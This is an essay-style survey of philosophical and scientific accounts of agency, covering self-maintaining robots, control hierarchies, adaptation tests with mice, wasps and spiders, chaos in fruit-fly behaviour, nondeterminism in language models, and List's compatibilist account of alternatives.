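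These programs supported each other and together compensated for threats to the pair. They fall short of the definition mainly because each would have kept running by itself if nobody had interfered, whereas the parts of a living cell break down unless the cell keeps replacing them. It is hard to see why this difference should matter so much. If every program on that computer had crashed after a minute unless another program repaired it, the pair would have met the condition, but that would hardly have made them agents. Supporters of the theory might accept that such a pair was a very simple agent, but if they don't, they need to say what it lacked.

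### Robots that keep themselves running

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots he called tortoises. They moved towards faint lights and away from bright ones. When the battery ran low, bright light no longer repelled them, so they could follow the lamp in their hutch to the charger. The tortoises changed their behaviour according to their own internal state, and this change kept them running.

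A robot tortoise with a flat battery was only switched off, though, and would have worked again after someone charged it. But laboratories can also store bacteria in freezers for years and then revive them, which doesn't prevent the bacteria from being agents while they are active. Unlike Walter's robots, an active bacterium is always breaking down and rebuilding itself. Barandiaran also observes that robots need people to design them and keep them in existence.

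Later researchers tried to make robots more like living things. EcoBot-III, which Ioannis Ieropoulos and colleagues presented in 2010, took in food and water, got electricity from the food in fuel cells and expelled the waste. This is more like eating than recharging from a socket, although bacteria in the fuel cells digested the food. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that the robots would have something to protect. If agency depends on self-maintenance, such machines are better candidates for it than any chess program, even if they are much less intelligent.

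Barandiaran and colleagues suggest habits as another possible source of norms. A habit can sustain itself, because repeating it strengthens it and neglecting it weakens it. A robot with a network of such habits might then have its own norms, based on maintaining a way of behaving rather than on keeping a body alive.

If agency is self-maintenance, then self-maintenance has to cover more than an organism's own survival, because animals don't always act to survive. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, and people go on hunger strike. One can explain the sting by the survival of the colony and the hunger strike by the striker's wish to stay true to her convictions. But if self-maintenance can mean maintaining a colony, a habit or a set of convictions, it no longer clearly separates organisms from software.

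One can also ask why agency should depend on survival. Suppose a drug made a cat immortal and never hungry. The cat would have no need to hunt, but if it pounced on a leaf blowing across the lawn, it would surely still be acting. The theory may explain how agency first arose, and why natural agents care about anything, without giving a condition that every agent must meet.

### Agency as depth of internal control

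In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea agree that agency depends on how a thing is organised, but they don't require self-maintenance or life. They think that something large usually guides the goal-directed behaviour of something small inside it. A dung beetle, for example, uses the polarised light of the sky to roll its ball away from the dung heap in a straight line, around stones and through grass. When experimenters fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way.

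Guidance of this kind isn't enough for agency, because it can come from outside the thing being guided. A current can carry a swimmer out to sea however hard she swims against it. Another swimmer may head out to sea to get away from noisy children. The noise plays a part, but she is directed mainly by her wish for quiet, which controls the nerves and muscles that move her. A thing is more of an agent when more of its guidance lies inside it.

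Babcock and McShea use "control" to mean that changes in one thing reliably produce corresponding changes in another. In a deterministic world, someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control it, because she can't get sixes by wanting them. They conclude that agency is compatible with determinism.

Agency comes in degrees, which depend roughly on how many levels of control a thing contains and how many such systems work side by side. A falling rock has almost none, a bacterium has a little, a beetle has more, and a human has far more. A hurricane also has some, because its overall rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. Babcock and McShea don't discuss fire, but a large wildfire seems to qualify in the same way, and to have more agency than a candle flame, because its column of rising air produces winds that drive the flames below.

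They accept a surprising consequence of their view, that a bacterium in a food gradient has less agency than one wandering where there is no gradient, because the gradient partly controls what the bacterium does. Likewise, a beetle that can't see the sky has more agency than one that can. They add that too much agency can be bad for an organism, and that the wandering bacterium eventually starves.

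This makes sense if agency means independence from outside influence. But people also use the word for the ability to do what one is trying to do, and the beetle with the shield has lost some of that ability. The account also gives no way to tell whose goal a thing is pursuing. A hurricane can rank above a rock on this account, but that doesn't show that the hurricane is trying to do anything.

How much agency software has on this account depends largely on what counts as a level. An operating system controls programs, a program controls its subroutines, and inside a language model a planned rhyme can control the words that lead up to it. Babcock and McShea mean physical structures that surround the parts they direct, and these software levels don't literally surround anything. If software levels count anyway, a language model with tools could have a fair amount of agency. It would have less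 with detailed instructions from a user than with vague ones, and by the same reasoning as for the wandering bacterium, it would have the most when nobody had told it to do anything.

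## Agency as adapting to consequences, and what that says of instinct

Babcock and McShea judge a system by the levels of control inside it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper from AI research, instead defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that has found its most profitable price would probably change it if it learned that customers now cared more about price. The firm is therefore an agent on this definition, and the rock is not.

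Kenton and colleagues think this improves on the method of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only a system's actual behaviour and so might wrongly classify the rock as an agent. The method of Kenton and colleagues needs experiments, or at least thought experiments, in which someone changes an action's consequences and checks whether the system's behaviour changes.

### A mouse on ice

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and in the left-hand square the rest of the time. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with a probability of

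0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and one that heads left gets it with a probability of 0.30.

If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap, and the mouse should head left. They also swap if the cheese is placed as before but the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. If the mouse switches direction when it learns of such a change, its choice of direction counts as a decision.

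Further changes can show what the mouse wants. If it gets the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because the ice no longer affects its chances of getting the cheese. And if its choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer affect its choice. If it still does, the cheese must be influencing the mouse in some way unrelated to what the choice achieves.

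The mouse also needs a chance to find out what has changed, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it back on the ice many times and recording its choices after it has finished learning. This makes the test fair, but the result can depend on how long the experimenters wait.

### A thermostat and a trained network

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat unchanged, set to 20 degrees. At 18 degrees the thermostat closes the switch, as before. The room cools to 16 degrees, the switch stays closed, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat could compensate for an open window in January because closing the switch still warmed the room, but it can't compensate when closing the switch cools it.

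Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, and counts as an agent.

They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts a network so that rewarded actions become more likely. If the actions had different effects, training would produce a different policy. After training, the policy is usually frozen, so it stays the same whatever effects its actions have. The training process is therefore an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not.

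This result is odd, because most people who watched a trained robot drive to its charger would call the robot the agent, if anything. But if someone swapped the wires to its left and right wheels, the robot might go on turning the wrong way until its battery ran out. People who put on goggles that turn the world upside down also fumble at first, but over several days they adjust without anyone having to retrain them.

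### A fire when the wind changes

A grass fire that is moving east will turn north if a strong wind starts to blow from the south. The wind acts on the fire directly, by tilting the flames and carrying embers towards the grass on the north side, so the turn doesn't show that the fire adapts to consequences. Testing for that requires changing where the fire's path leads, as firefighters do when they burn off a strip of grass ahead of it. The fire still goes north, even though it will die out when it reaches the bare ground and there may be enough grass to the west to burn for days.

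The mouse's choice stops depending on the cheese once the choice has no effect. But a fire would follow the wind even if the direction it spread made no difference to how long it burned, so it does not follow the wind to bring about any result.

Kenton and colleagues accept that what the test counts as a decision depends on which variables the observer includes. If she omits the real decision, the test will treat something which that decision controls as a decision. Suppose a crew lights a controlled burn to protect a village, and would have lit it somewhere else if the wind had been different. If the observer records the wind, the place where the fire starts and the fate of the village, but not the crew, the fire will always seem to start in the right place, and the test will treat its starting place as a decision.

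### Instinct as a frozen policy

Natural selection resembles training in that it can adapt a species to new consequences while each individual behaves as before. Male field crickets sing by rubbing their wings together, which attracts females. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, their song also attracts a fly whose larvae eat the cricket alive. In 2006 Marlene Zuk and colleagues reported that more than 90 per cent of the males there had become silent in fewer than 20 generations, because a mutation had altered their wings. The males had not learned to keep quiet, and later researchers found that silent males still moved their wings as if singing.

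If a training process is an agent, natural selection acting on a population of crickets would seem to be one too, since it would have produced different crickets if singing had been safe. Few biologists would accept this, because selection involves no foresight; the singing males left fewer offspring. But training a network involves no foresight either. One can accept both as agents, or require the adapting to happen within an individual, in which case neither qualifies.

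The best-known evidence that instinct is fixed comes from a 1938 paper by Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the modern study of animal behaviour. When an egg rolls out of her nest, a greylag goose stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping away. When Lorenz and Tinbergen took the egg away after she had started, she went on drawing her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements largely stopped.

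So the goose's sideways movements responded to the egg, while her pull continued to the end even though it achieved nothing. Over those few seconds, the pull was as fixed as a frozen policy. This doesn't show that the goose could never adapt. To find that out, someone would have to take the egg away many times and see whether she stopped pulling.

Learned behaviour can become just as rigid. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets and later became ill after eating them. He then gave them the lever again, without any pellets. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets pressed less than rats that had not come to associate the food with illness, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much. The longer training had turned the pressing into a habit that no longer depended on whether the rat wanted the pellets. It would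 be strange to say that the extra training stopped the rats from being agents, so the test seems better suited to judging particular behaviours than whole animals.

### The digger wasp and her retellers

In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described a digger wasp that paralyses crickets to feed her young. She drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. While she was inside, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. She brought it back to the entrance and went in again without it. Fabre moved the cricket forty times with the same wasp, and she never pulled it straight in.

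Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, made the story famous by retelling it in a 1963 book about the brain, where he compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus, *Sphex*, for mechanical behaviour that only looks intelligent. He considered it the opposite of how people see themselves. Dennett used the word to express a worry about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

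*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) compared these retellings with the original reports. Fabre himself had found another colony of the same species where the wasps, after two or three attempts, began to pull the cricket straight in. He treated them as exceptions. The book from which Wooldridge apparently took the story also mentioned, in the same paragraph, an American wasp that had changed her behaviour. Wooldridge left out this wasp, and Hofstadter and Dennett relied on Wooldridge.

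The American naturalists George and Elizabeth Peckham studied that wasp. Keijzer also describes later studies by Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann.

| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the observer kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| The Peckhams, about 1900 | One American *Sphex* | She pulled it straight in after about four repeats on two of the days and seven on the last |
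| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repeats before a wasp pulled it straight in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 pulled it in sooner, 5 gave up searching for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The popular story is partly true, since the largest group of Brockmann's wasps never broke out of the loop. But repeating the visit may have been useful even for those wasps. Some digger wasps use the visit to turn round inside the burrow, and Brockmann thought that repeating it helped to prevent the prey from getting stuck. One of Teschner's wasps nested on a steep slope, where her caterpillar kept sliding away on its own. After six failures she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, held it in place with her legs while she turned, and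 got it in.

Baerends also found that the species that could repeat itself 20 times was flexible in other ways. A mother inspects each of her nests, and the size of the larva and the food left there affect how many caterpillars she brings that day and the next. He showed this by changing the contents of artificial nests. She might be following a fixed rule that takes the contents of the nest as input, but the rule is much better than you would guess from the story about the cricket.

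### What Portia does when a route fails

In the rainforest, *Portia* found its way to a rock above its prey's web. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson reported laboratory experiments on such detours. A *Portia* on a raised platform could see a lure made from a dead spider. Two routes started nearby, but only one led all the way to the lure. To reach either route, the spider had to climb down to where it could no longer see the lure. Significantly more often than not, it chose the complete route, even when it first had to walk away from the lure and past the start of the incomplete one.

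The spiders must have based their choice on what they had seen from the platform. When the experimenters changed which route worked, the spiders changed their choices, much as the mouse would after someone moved the cheese. Still, a fixed rule, such as heading for whatever seems connected to the prey, might produce the same choices.

Jackson, Tarsitano and a colleague reported another experiment in 2001 that comes closer to what Kenton and colleagues have in mind. The experimenters put a *Portia* on a small island in a tray of water. The spider could try to escape by leaping or by swimming, and they had decided at random which would work. They made small waves that carried the spider towards the edge of the tray if it chose that method, and back to the island if it chose the other. Spiders tended to repeat a method that had worked and to switch after one that had failed.

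Leaping worked for some of these spiders and swimming for others, so an inherited preference for either can't explain the result. The spiders were responding to what their own actions had achieved. This result is better evidence of adapting to consequences than the hour-long detour.

### Whether selection is the author of instinct

Even if a spider adapts, one could say that natural selection gave it the ability and so deserves the credit. Desmond (2023), in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, sets out an argument of this kind as a challenge to accounts that define agency by goals:

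1. An animal's behaviour *B* depends on what it senses, Γ, so that *B* = *f*(Γ).
2. If *f* is computable, one can write it as a set of commands of the form "if you sense this, do that".
3. Natural selection could have shaped those commands over many generations.
4. Selection would then have decided in advance what the animal does, and the animal would no more be the cause of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is.

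Desmond considers the reply that *f* may not be computable. For some problems with incomplete information, no program can work out the ideal solution. But an animal only needs a good enough solution, and it is hard to see why behaviour would be more the animal's own merely because no program could reproduce it.

Another reply is that animals often cope with situations none of their ancestors met, so selection can't have shaped a response to those situations. No earlier *Portia* had to deal with Jackson's waves. As Desmond notes, though, a new situation may contain old cues. Selection could also have favoured a general rule, such as "repeat what worked", that covers any number of new situations. In that case, selection could have fixed at most how the spider learns, since whether it leaps or swims on its second attempt depends on what happened on its first.

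Desmond thinks that agency begins where inherited goals conflict. Suppose a lion approaches a grazing gazelle. Hunger favours staying and fear favours running, and for a moment neither is stronger. The gazelle may turn its head to get a better view, or move a little way off to see whether the lion follows. On his account, natural selection has given the gazelle both goals but hasn't determined which should take priority this time, so the gazelle has to decide.

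Desmond objects that a rock balanced on a ledge also falls to one side or the other, perhaps because of a breath of wind. The gazelle, unlike the rock, looks for information that bears on its goals. But selection might also have shaped the rule "when in doubt, look again", and an engineer could give that rule to a robot. Conflict between goals may be a good sign that an animal is doing more than reacting, but it doesn't make the animal's behaviour independent of its evolutionary history.

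The argument is weakest where it assumes that selection and the animal can't both be causes of what the animal does. Parents who pushed their child to learn the violin explain why she can play, but she is still the one who plays. In the same way, selection can explain why geese retrieve eggs, but it is still the goose that retrieves a particular egg. The same reasoning applies to the lawnmower and its designer, though it doesn't make the lawnmower an agent.

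### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues also treat adaptation as necessary for agency, though not as sufficient. They sort systems by how the output *R* depends on the input *I*, with ε standing for random error:

- Class I: *R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*). The system scales its input up or down and has no memory. Apart from the error, anyone who knows the scaling can work out the input from the output.
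- Class II: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*). The system changes its input in a way that one can't undo, and it may remember past inputs, but the rule *T* stays the same.
- Class III: *Rₜ* = *Tₜ*[*Iₜ*] + ε*ₜ*, with *Tₜ*₊₁ = *G*(*Tₜ*, *Rₜ*). Each output can change the rule that the system applies to its next input.

Only Class III systems can be agents. These include living networks of neurons and recurrent neural networks, which are artificial networks that feed some of their activity back into themselves.

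Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently. They give "classical on/off thermostats" as an example of Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" as an example of Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control. The two examples can't be reconciled by saying that only the Class II thermostats need memory. Many thermostats do need it, because one that switches on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21 needs a record of whether it was already on when the room is at 20. A thermostat with a single threshold needs no memory, but it still doesn't fit Class I, because nobody can tell from "on" whether the room is at 12 degrees or 18. Kagan and colleagues also list applying a threshold among the things that Class II systems do.

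Their simulation doesn't help, because the simulated thermostat is a timer that switches on and off at regular intervals whatever its input. But none of this puts an ordinary thermostat in Class III, so their main conclusion about it still stands.

The boundary between Class II and Class III is a bigger problem, because the function *G*, which changes the rule, is itself fixed. If we count the current rule *Tₜ* as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows one unchanging rule and belongs in Class II. Any deterministic program fits the formula *f*(*s*, *i*) = (*s*′, *o*), including one that learns, because what it has learned is part of the state *s*. Whether a system changes its rule or only its memory therefore depends partly on how we describe it. For example, the activity of a recurrent network with frozen connections changes from moment to moment, but the equations that govern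 it do not.

Kagan and colleagues also require less than Kenton and colleagues in one respect. Their example of a Class III system, an electronic component that adjusts its sensitivity based on its own recent activity, would count as adaptive even if its output affected nothing.

### A frozen language model in the middle of a task

A language model with frozen weights can also be described in both ways, because the text it reads grows during a task to include the results of everything it has tried.

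Suppose a language model controls the heater. It can read the temperature and send the commands "on" and "off", and it is instructed to keep the room at 20 degrees. Then someone replaces the heater with the cooler. The model sends "on" and the temperature falls. After a few such readings, the model's input contains good evidence that "on" now cools the room. A model that inferred this and sent "off" would have done what the thermostat could not, without any change to its weights.

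This thought experiment is plausible. In 2020 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, describes today's AI agents as able to revise their plans and check their progress while working on a task.

Kenton and colleagues say only that a frozen policy is not an agent "in general", so such cases may be exceptions. Whether the model adapts depends on what counts as one trial. It can adapt several times within one conversation if each command is a trial. But if a trial is a whole conversation, the model usually starts the next one with the same weights and none of the old text, so it hasn't adapted.

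The shorter trial seems more reasonable, because people don't usually require an agent to remember what it learned. The Peckhams' wasp broke out of her loop one day and returned to it the next. After brain surgery in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could form hardly any lasting memories of events. He could still hold a conversation and change his mind during it, and nobody concluded that he had stopped being an agent.

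By the same reasoning, some programs adapt without learning. An ordinary chess program has the rules built in, so if stalemate started to count as a win, it would keep treating stalemate as a draw until somebody rewrote it. Other programs read the rules of a game before they play it, and would look for stalemates if given the new rule. Such a program can be completely deterministic and still pass the test, provided that someone tells it what has changed.

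### How far language models use their abilities for a goal

Being able to adapt is different from making an effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the second. They define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result).

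A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak system can therefore score highly.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

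The models could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent, so they needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the program running the test replaced a fifth of the model's moves with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

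Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task. None clearly reached a score of 1 on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got three readings above 10 centimetres, although no block could be that large. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but started building without taking them.

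Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, and in mostly the same order in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model, at least when it is stacking blocks.

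These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. It is also unclear how much a low score counts against agency. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times. Animals also weigh a goal against the energy it takes. A model that measures each block once may be trying both to finish quickly and to build the tower, while giving the tower less weight than the user would like.

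## Whether determinism, chaos or randomness makes the difference

A program can pursue a goal and adapt to consequences, yet do exactly the same thing whenever it starts from the same state. Many people feel this counts against calling it an agent. Fires and animals never seem to repeat themselves exactly, so perhaps animals have something that programs lack, such as chaos or real randomness.

### Chaos leaves only one future

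A pocket calculator can produce chaos by repeatedly replacing a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289, and the numbers keep jumping around without settling down.

Now start from 0.2000001, which is one ten-millionth higher. On average, the gap between the two sequences roughly doubles at each step.

| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.2000001 |
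|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2000001 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1479 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| 23 | 0.126 | 0.975 |

Doubling 23 times multiplies the gap by about 8.4 million, which turns one ten-millionth into 0.84, or most of the range. Someone who knew the starting number to seven decimal places could therefore forecast about 20 steps. Knowing it a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten steps.

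The rule is still deterministic because each number has exactly one successor. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.2 and makes no rounding errors will get the same number at step 23.

Steward thinks that an agent needs more than one physically possible future, given the entire past and the laws of nature. Chaos makes the futures of two slightly different states diverge, but each state still has only one future, so chaos doesn't meet this condition. If turbulent air makes a grass fire chaotic, the details that determine whether it will cross a road may be impossible to measure, but they still determine it. A program that runs the rule above also has only one possible future.

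Chaos could matter indirectly. If some of the smallest events in nature are random, chaos can magnify one of them until it makes a visible difference. A fire might then have an open future. But that openness would come from the randomness and wouldn't make the fire an agent.

Unpredictability doesn't make something an agent, as fires show, but people tend to see agency in what they can't predict. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on an internet forum, claims that agency is often only the observer's inability to explain and predict. Someone who keeps failing to get out of a tornado's way may feel that it is chasing him. In the replies, a video-game player says he learned to predict his friends so well that it felt like playing against the computer. But another commenter, who had written a simulated robot that hunts for food, was willing to credit it with limited agency even though he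 knew exactly how it worked.

### Fruit flies with nothing to look at

If an animal's behaviour varies when nothing around it changes, the variation must come from inside. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues studied this in fruit flies (*Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, 2007). They glued each fly to a copper hook and attached the hook to a meter that recorded the fly's attempts to turn left or right. The fly could beat its wings but stayed in the middle of an evenly lit drum 58 millimetres across.

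The experiment used three groups of 13 flies, and each fly flew for 30 minutes. One group saw only blank white, whatever they did. Flies in the other two groups could rotate the drum by trying to turn. The drum had a single black stripe for one of these groups and an even pattern for the other.

The flies in the blank drum still turned suddenly at irregular intervals. Maye and colleagues then tested whether various random processes could have produced those intervals.

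- If turns happened by chance at a constant average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, there would have been fewer long intervals.
- If the rate itself varied at random, the intervals could have had about the right mixture of lengths. But their order would not have mattered, and for the flies it did.
- A chain of random processes, each setting the rate of the next, came closer. But it still produced weaker links between distant intervals than the flies did.

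The researchers also used part of each recording to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which effects need not be proportional to their causes, improved the forecasts slightly for the intervals and more for the raw recordings of turning.

Nerve cells are nonlinear, so this result might have meant very little. To check, the researchers simulated a fly with three connected nonlinear units. When they tuned it to turn like a real fly, the forecasts showed no sign of nonlinearity. The sign appeared only when they made the units unstable, and then the simulated fly no longer behaved like a real one. They concluded that a fly's brain is unstable as well as nonlinear, so small differences inside it grow.

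They describe the flies' behaviour as fundamentally indeterministic, but also say that the processes behind it may well be deterministic. By "indeterministic" they seem to mean that nobody can predict the behaviour exactly, which is equally true of the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Björn Brembs, one of the researchers, later developed this into an account of free will in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010). He argues that evolution favours variable behaviour because other animals exploit predictable behaviour. When a fish senses a sudden change of pressure on one side, it darts off in the other direction. The tentacled snake uses its body to startle the fish from the side away from its head, so that the fish darts into the snake's mouth. Cockroaches are harder to intercept because they flee from a puff of air at an angle that varies from one escape to the next.

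Brains can also control how much behaviour varies. If researchers heat a tethered fly whenever it starts to turn left, it learns to make fewer left turns. Brembs thinks an unstable brain amplifies tiny disturbances and can adjust how much it amplifies them. He says nobody knows whether the disturbances involve quantum randomness or only the thermal motion of molecules, and that it makes no difference to his account. He accepts that pure chance would not be freedom and places free will somewhere between chance and necessity.

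This is plausible as biology, but Brembs goes too far when he writes that "deterministic behaviour can never be evolutionarily stable". The snake catches the fish because it can predict what the fish will do. If a cockroach's brain chose the angle of escape with a good pseudo-random generator, the cockroach would be deterministic and just as hard to catch. Similarly, *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* reports that a purely deterministic controller was enough to make a robot's behaviour vary in ways that an observer could not trace to their source.

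The fly experiment is good evidence against the idea that a fly is a reflex machine with some noise added. The turns start inside the fly and have a structure, which supports the view that a fly is a source of its own movements. But the data can't show that the fly has more than one possible future. To test that directly, someone would have to return the fly's brain, and everything acting on it, to exactly the same state and see whether the fly turned the same way again. Without that test, differences between turns may be caused by a detail nobody measured, as with Mitchell's noisy neurons.

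The same is true of later work from Brembs's group. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, let fruit flies choose between a bright and a dark arm of a maze, and about 70 per cent walked into the bright one. They attribute such choices to a combination of lasting individual differences and spontaneity. But one would expect a 70–30 split whether each fly chose at random with a bias toward the bright arm or hidden details of its brain had already fixed its choice.

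### One language model, with and without chance

Engineers can put a language model back in the same state and run it again, which nobody can do with a fly. They can also control how much chance is involved, without changing the model's weights, by adjusting a setting called temperature. This setting affects how the program picks the next fragment of text from the model's list of probabilities. At zero, the program always picks the most probable fragment. At higher settings, it uses pseudo-random numbers and sometimes picks a less probable one.

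In practice, a model may give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

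The differences arose because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affected the order of the additions. One person's answer could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server. Usually the effect was too small to matter, but occasionally it changed which fragment was most probable, and the rest of the text then differed too.

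The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the usual software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first reproducible version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

None of the original variation had to be strictly random. It looked random to a user who knew only her own question, but someone who knew how the server had grouped everyone's requests could in principle have worked out each answer.

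Suppose a language model with tools is debugging a program. It reads an error message, identifies a file as the likely source, runs a test to check, and repairs the file. An engineer then switches on the reproducible setting and gives it the same task again. With either setting, the model has the same information about the mistake and can try something else if a test fails, so few people would say it was an agent only the first time. It would be just as strange to say it became an agent because another customer's request arrived at the same moment.

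Steward could agree that the setting makes no difference, because pseudo-random numbers and busy servers don't give the model an open future. A Geiger counter might, but as discussed earlier, she needn't accept that this would make the model an agent.

Some variation is still useful. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported that a language model often gets stuck repeating itself if the program always chooses the most probable continuation, but too much randomness makes the text incoherent. Brembs makes a similar point about animals, for which variation is valuable as long as it is controlled. However, pseudo-random numbers can get a model out of a loop just as well as random numbers from radioactive decay.

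### Alternatives at the level of goals

Most philosophers don't think that determinism rules out free will. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be real. About 19 per cent favoured libertarianism, which holds that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and about 11 per cent thought that there is no free will. Even more philosophers would probably say that agency is compatible with determinism, since most think that cats have agency but not free will.

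Some compatibilists say a free agent doesn't need alternatives. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church told him to take back his criticisms. Dennett thinks Luther's stand was his own free act even if he could not have done anything else. List thinks Luther did have an alternative. He could have given way, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Since List makes alternatives a condition of free will, he has to explain how a deterministic system could have any.

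He argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Consider a program that steers a robot to its charger. At a junction, the robot can go left or right, and both corridors lead to the charger and are equally long. To break the tie, the program looks at a hidden bit in its memory, which switches between 0 and 1 at every step. If we write the full state as (place, bit), the rule at the junction is

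*f*(junction, 0) = (left corridor, 1)

*f*(junction, 1) = (right corridor, 0)

Each full state has only one next state, so the program is deterministic. But we can also describe the robot in terms of goals and beliefs, as being at the junction, wanting to reach the charger and believing that both corridors lead there. This description fits both full states, one of which leads left and the other right, so at this level the robot has two possible next steps.

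In general, something can happen next at the higher level if at least one of the lower-level states that fit the description leads to it. A system can therefore be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. List thinks the level of goals and choices is the right one for asking what an agent can do, because the best explanations of what agents do are at that level. So he doesn't mean only that observers are ignorant of the bit.

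Dice and fires also have alternatives in this sense. The description "someone has thrown a die across a table" fits many exact states, and each of the six numbers follows from some of them. The description "a grass fire is approaching a road in a strong wind" fits some states in which an ember will carry the fire across and others in which it won't. If alternatives at a higher level were enough for agency, dice and fires would be agents.

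List can reply that he means alternatives at the level of agency, and that dice and fires have no such level because they have no beliefs or goals. This is a good reply, but it leaves his other conditions, intentional agency and causal control, to distinguish agents from everything else. The hidden bit does not help to make that distinction. The robot was already heading for its charger before it reached the junction, and it would still have been doing so if its programmer had made it turn left every time.

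The hidden bit also makes no difference when one option is clearly better. If the robot believes the left corridor is shorter and always prefers the shorter route, every full state that fits this description leads left, so the robot has only one possible next step even at the level of goals. Yet List wants to allow for choices like this. He dislikes alcoholic drinks, so he always orders something else in a restaurant. His friends can predict this, but he says the choice is still his and he could choose otherwise.

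He could say that a person's beliefs and preferences rarely determine exactly what she will do. Or he could rely on his point that explaining something as a choice already assumes options. On that view, the robot had the option of turning right if it considered turning right and rejected it. This seems closer to what people ordinarily mean by an option, and it applies whether or not there is a hidden bit.

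An incompatibilist will object that List is answering a different question. If the bit was 0, the robot was going to turn left, and leaving the bit out of the description doesn't remove it from the robot. Similarly, a face-down card could be any of 52 as far as the players know, but it is already one particular card. Steward says that reconciling agency, as she understands it, with determinism would take "some rather fancy compatibilist footwork".

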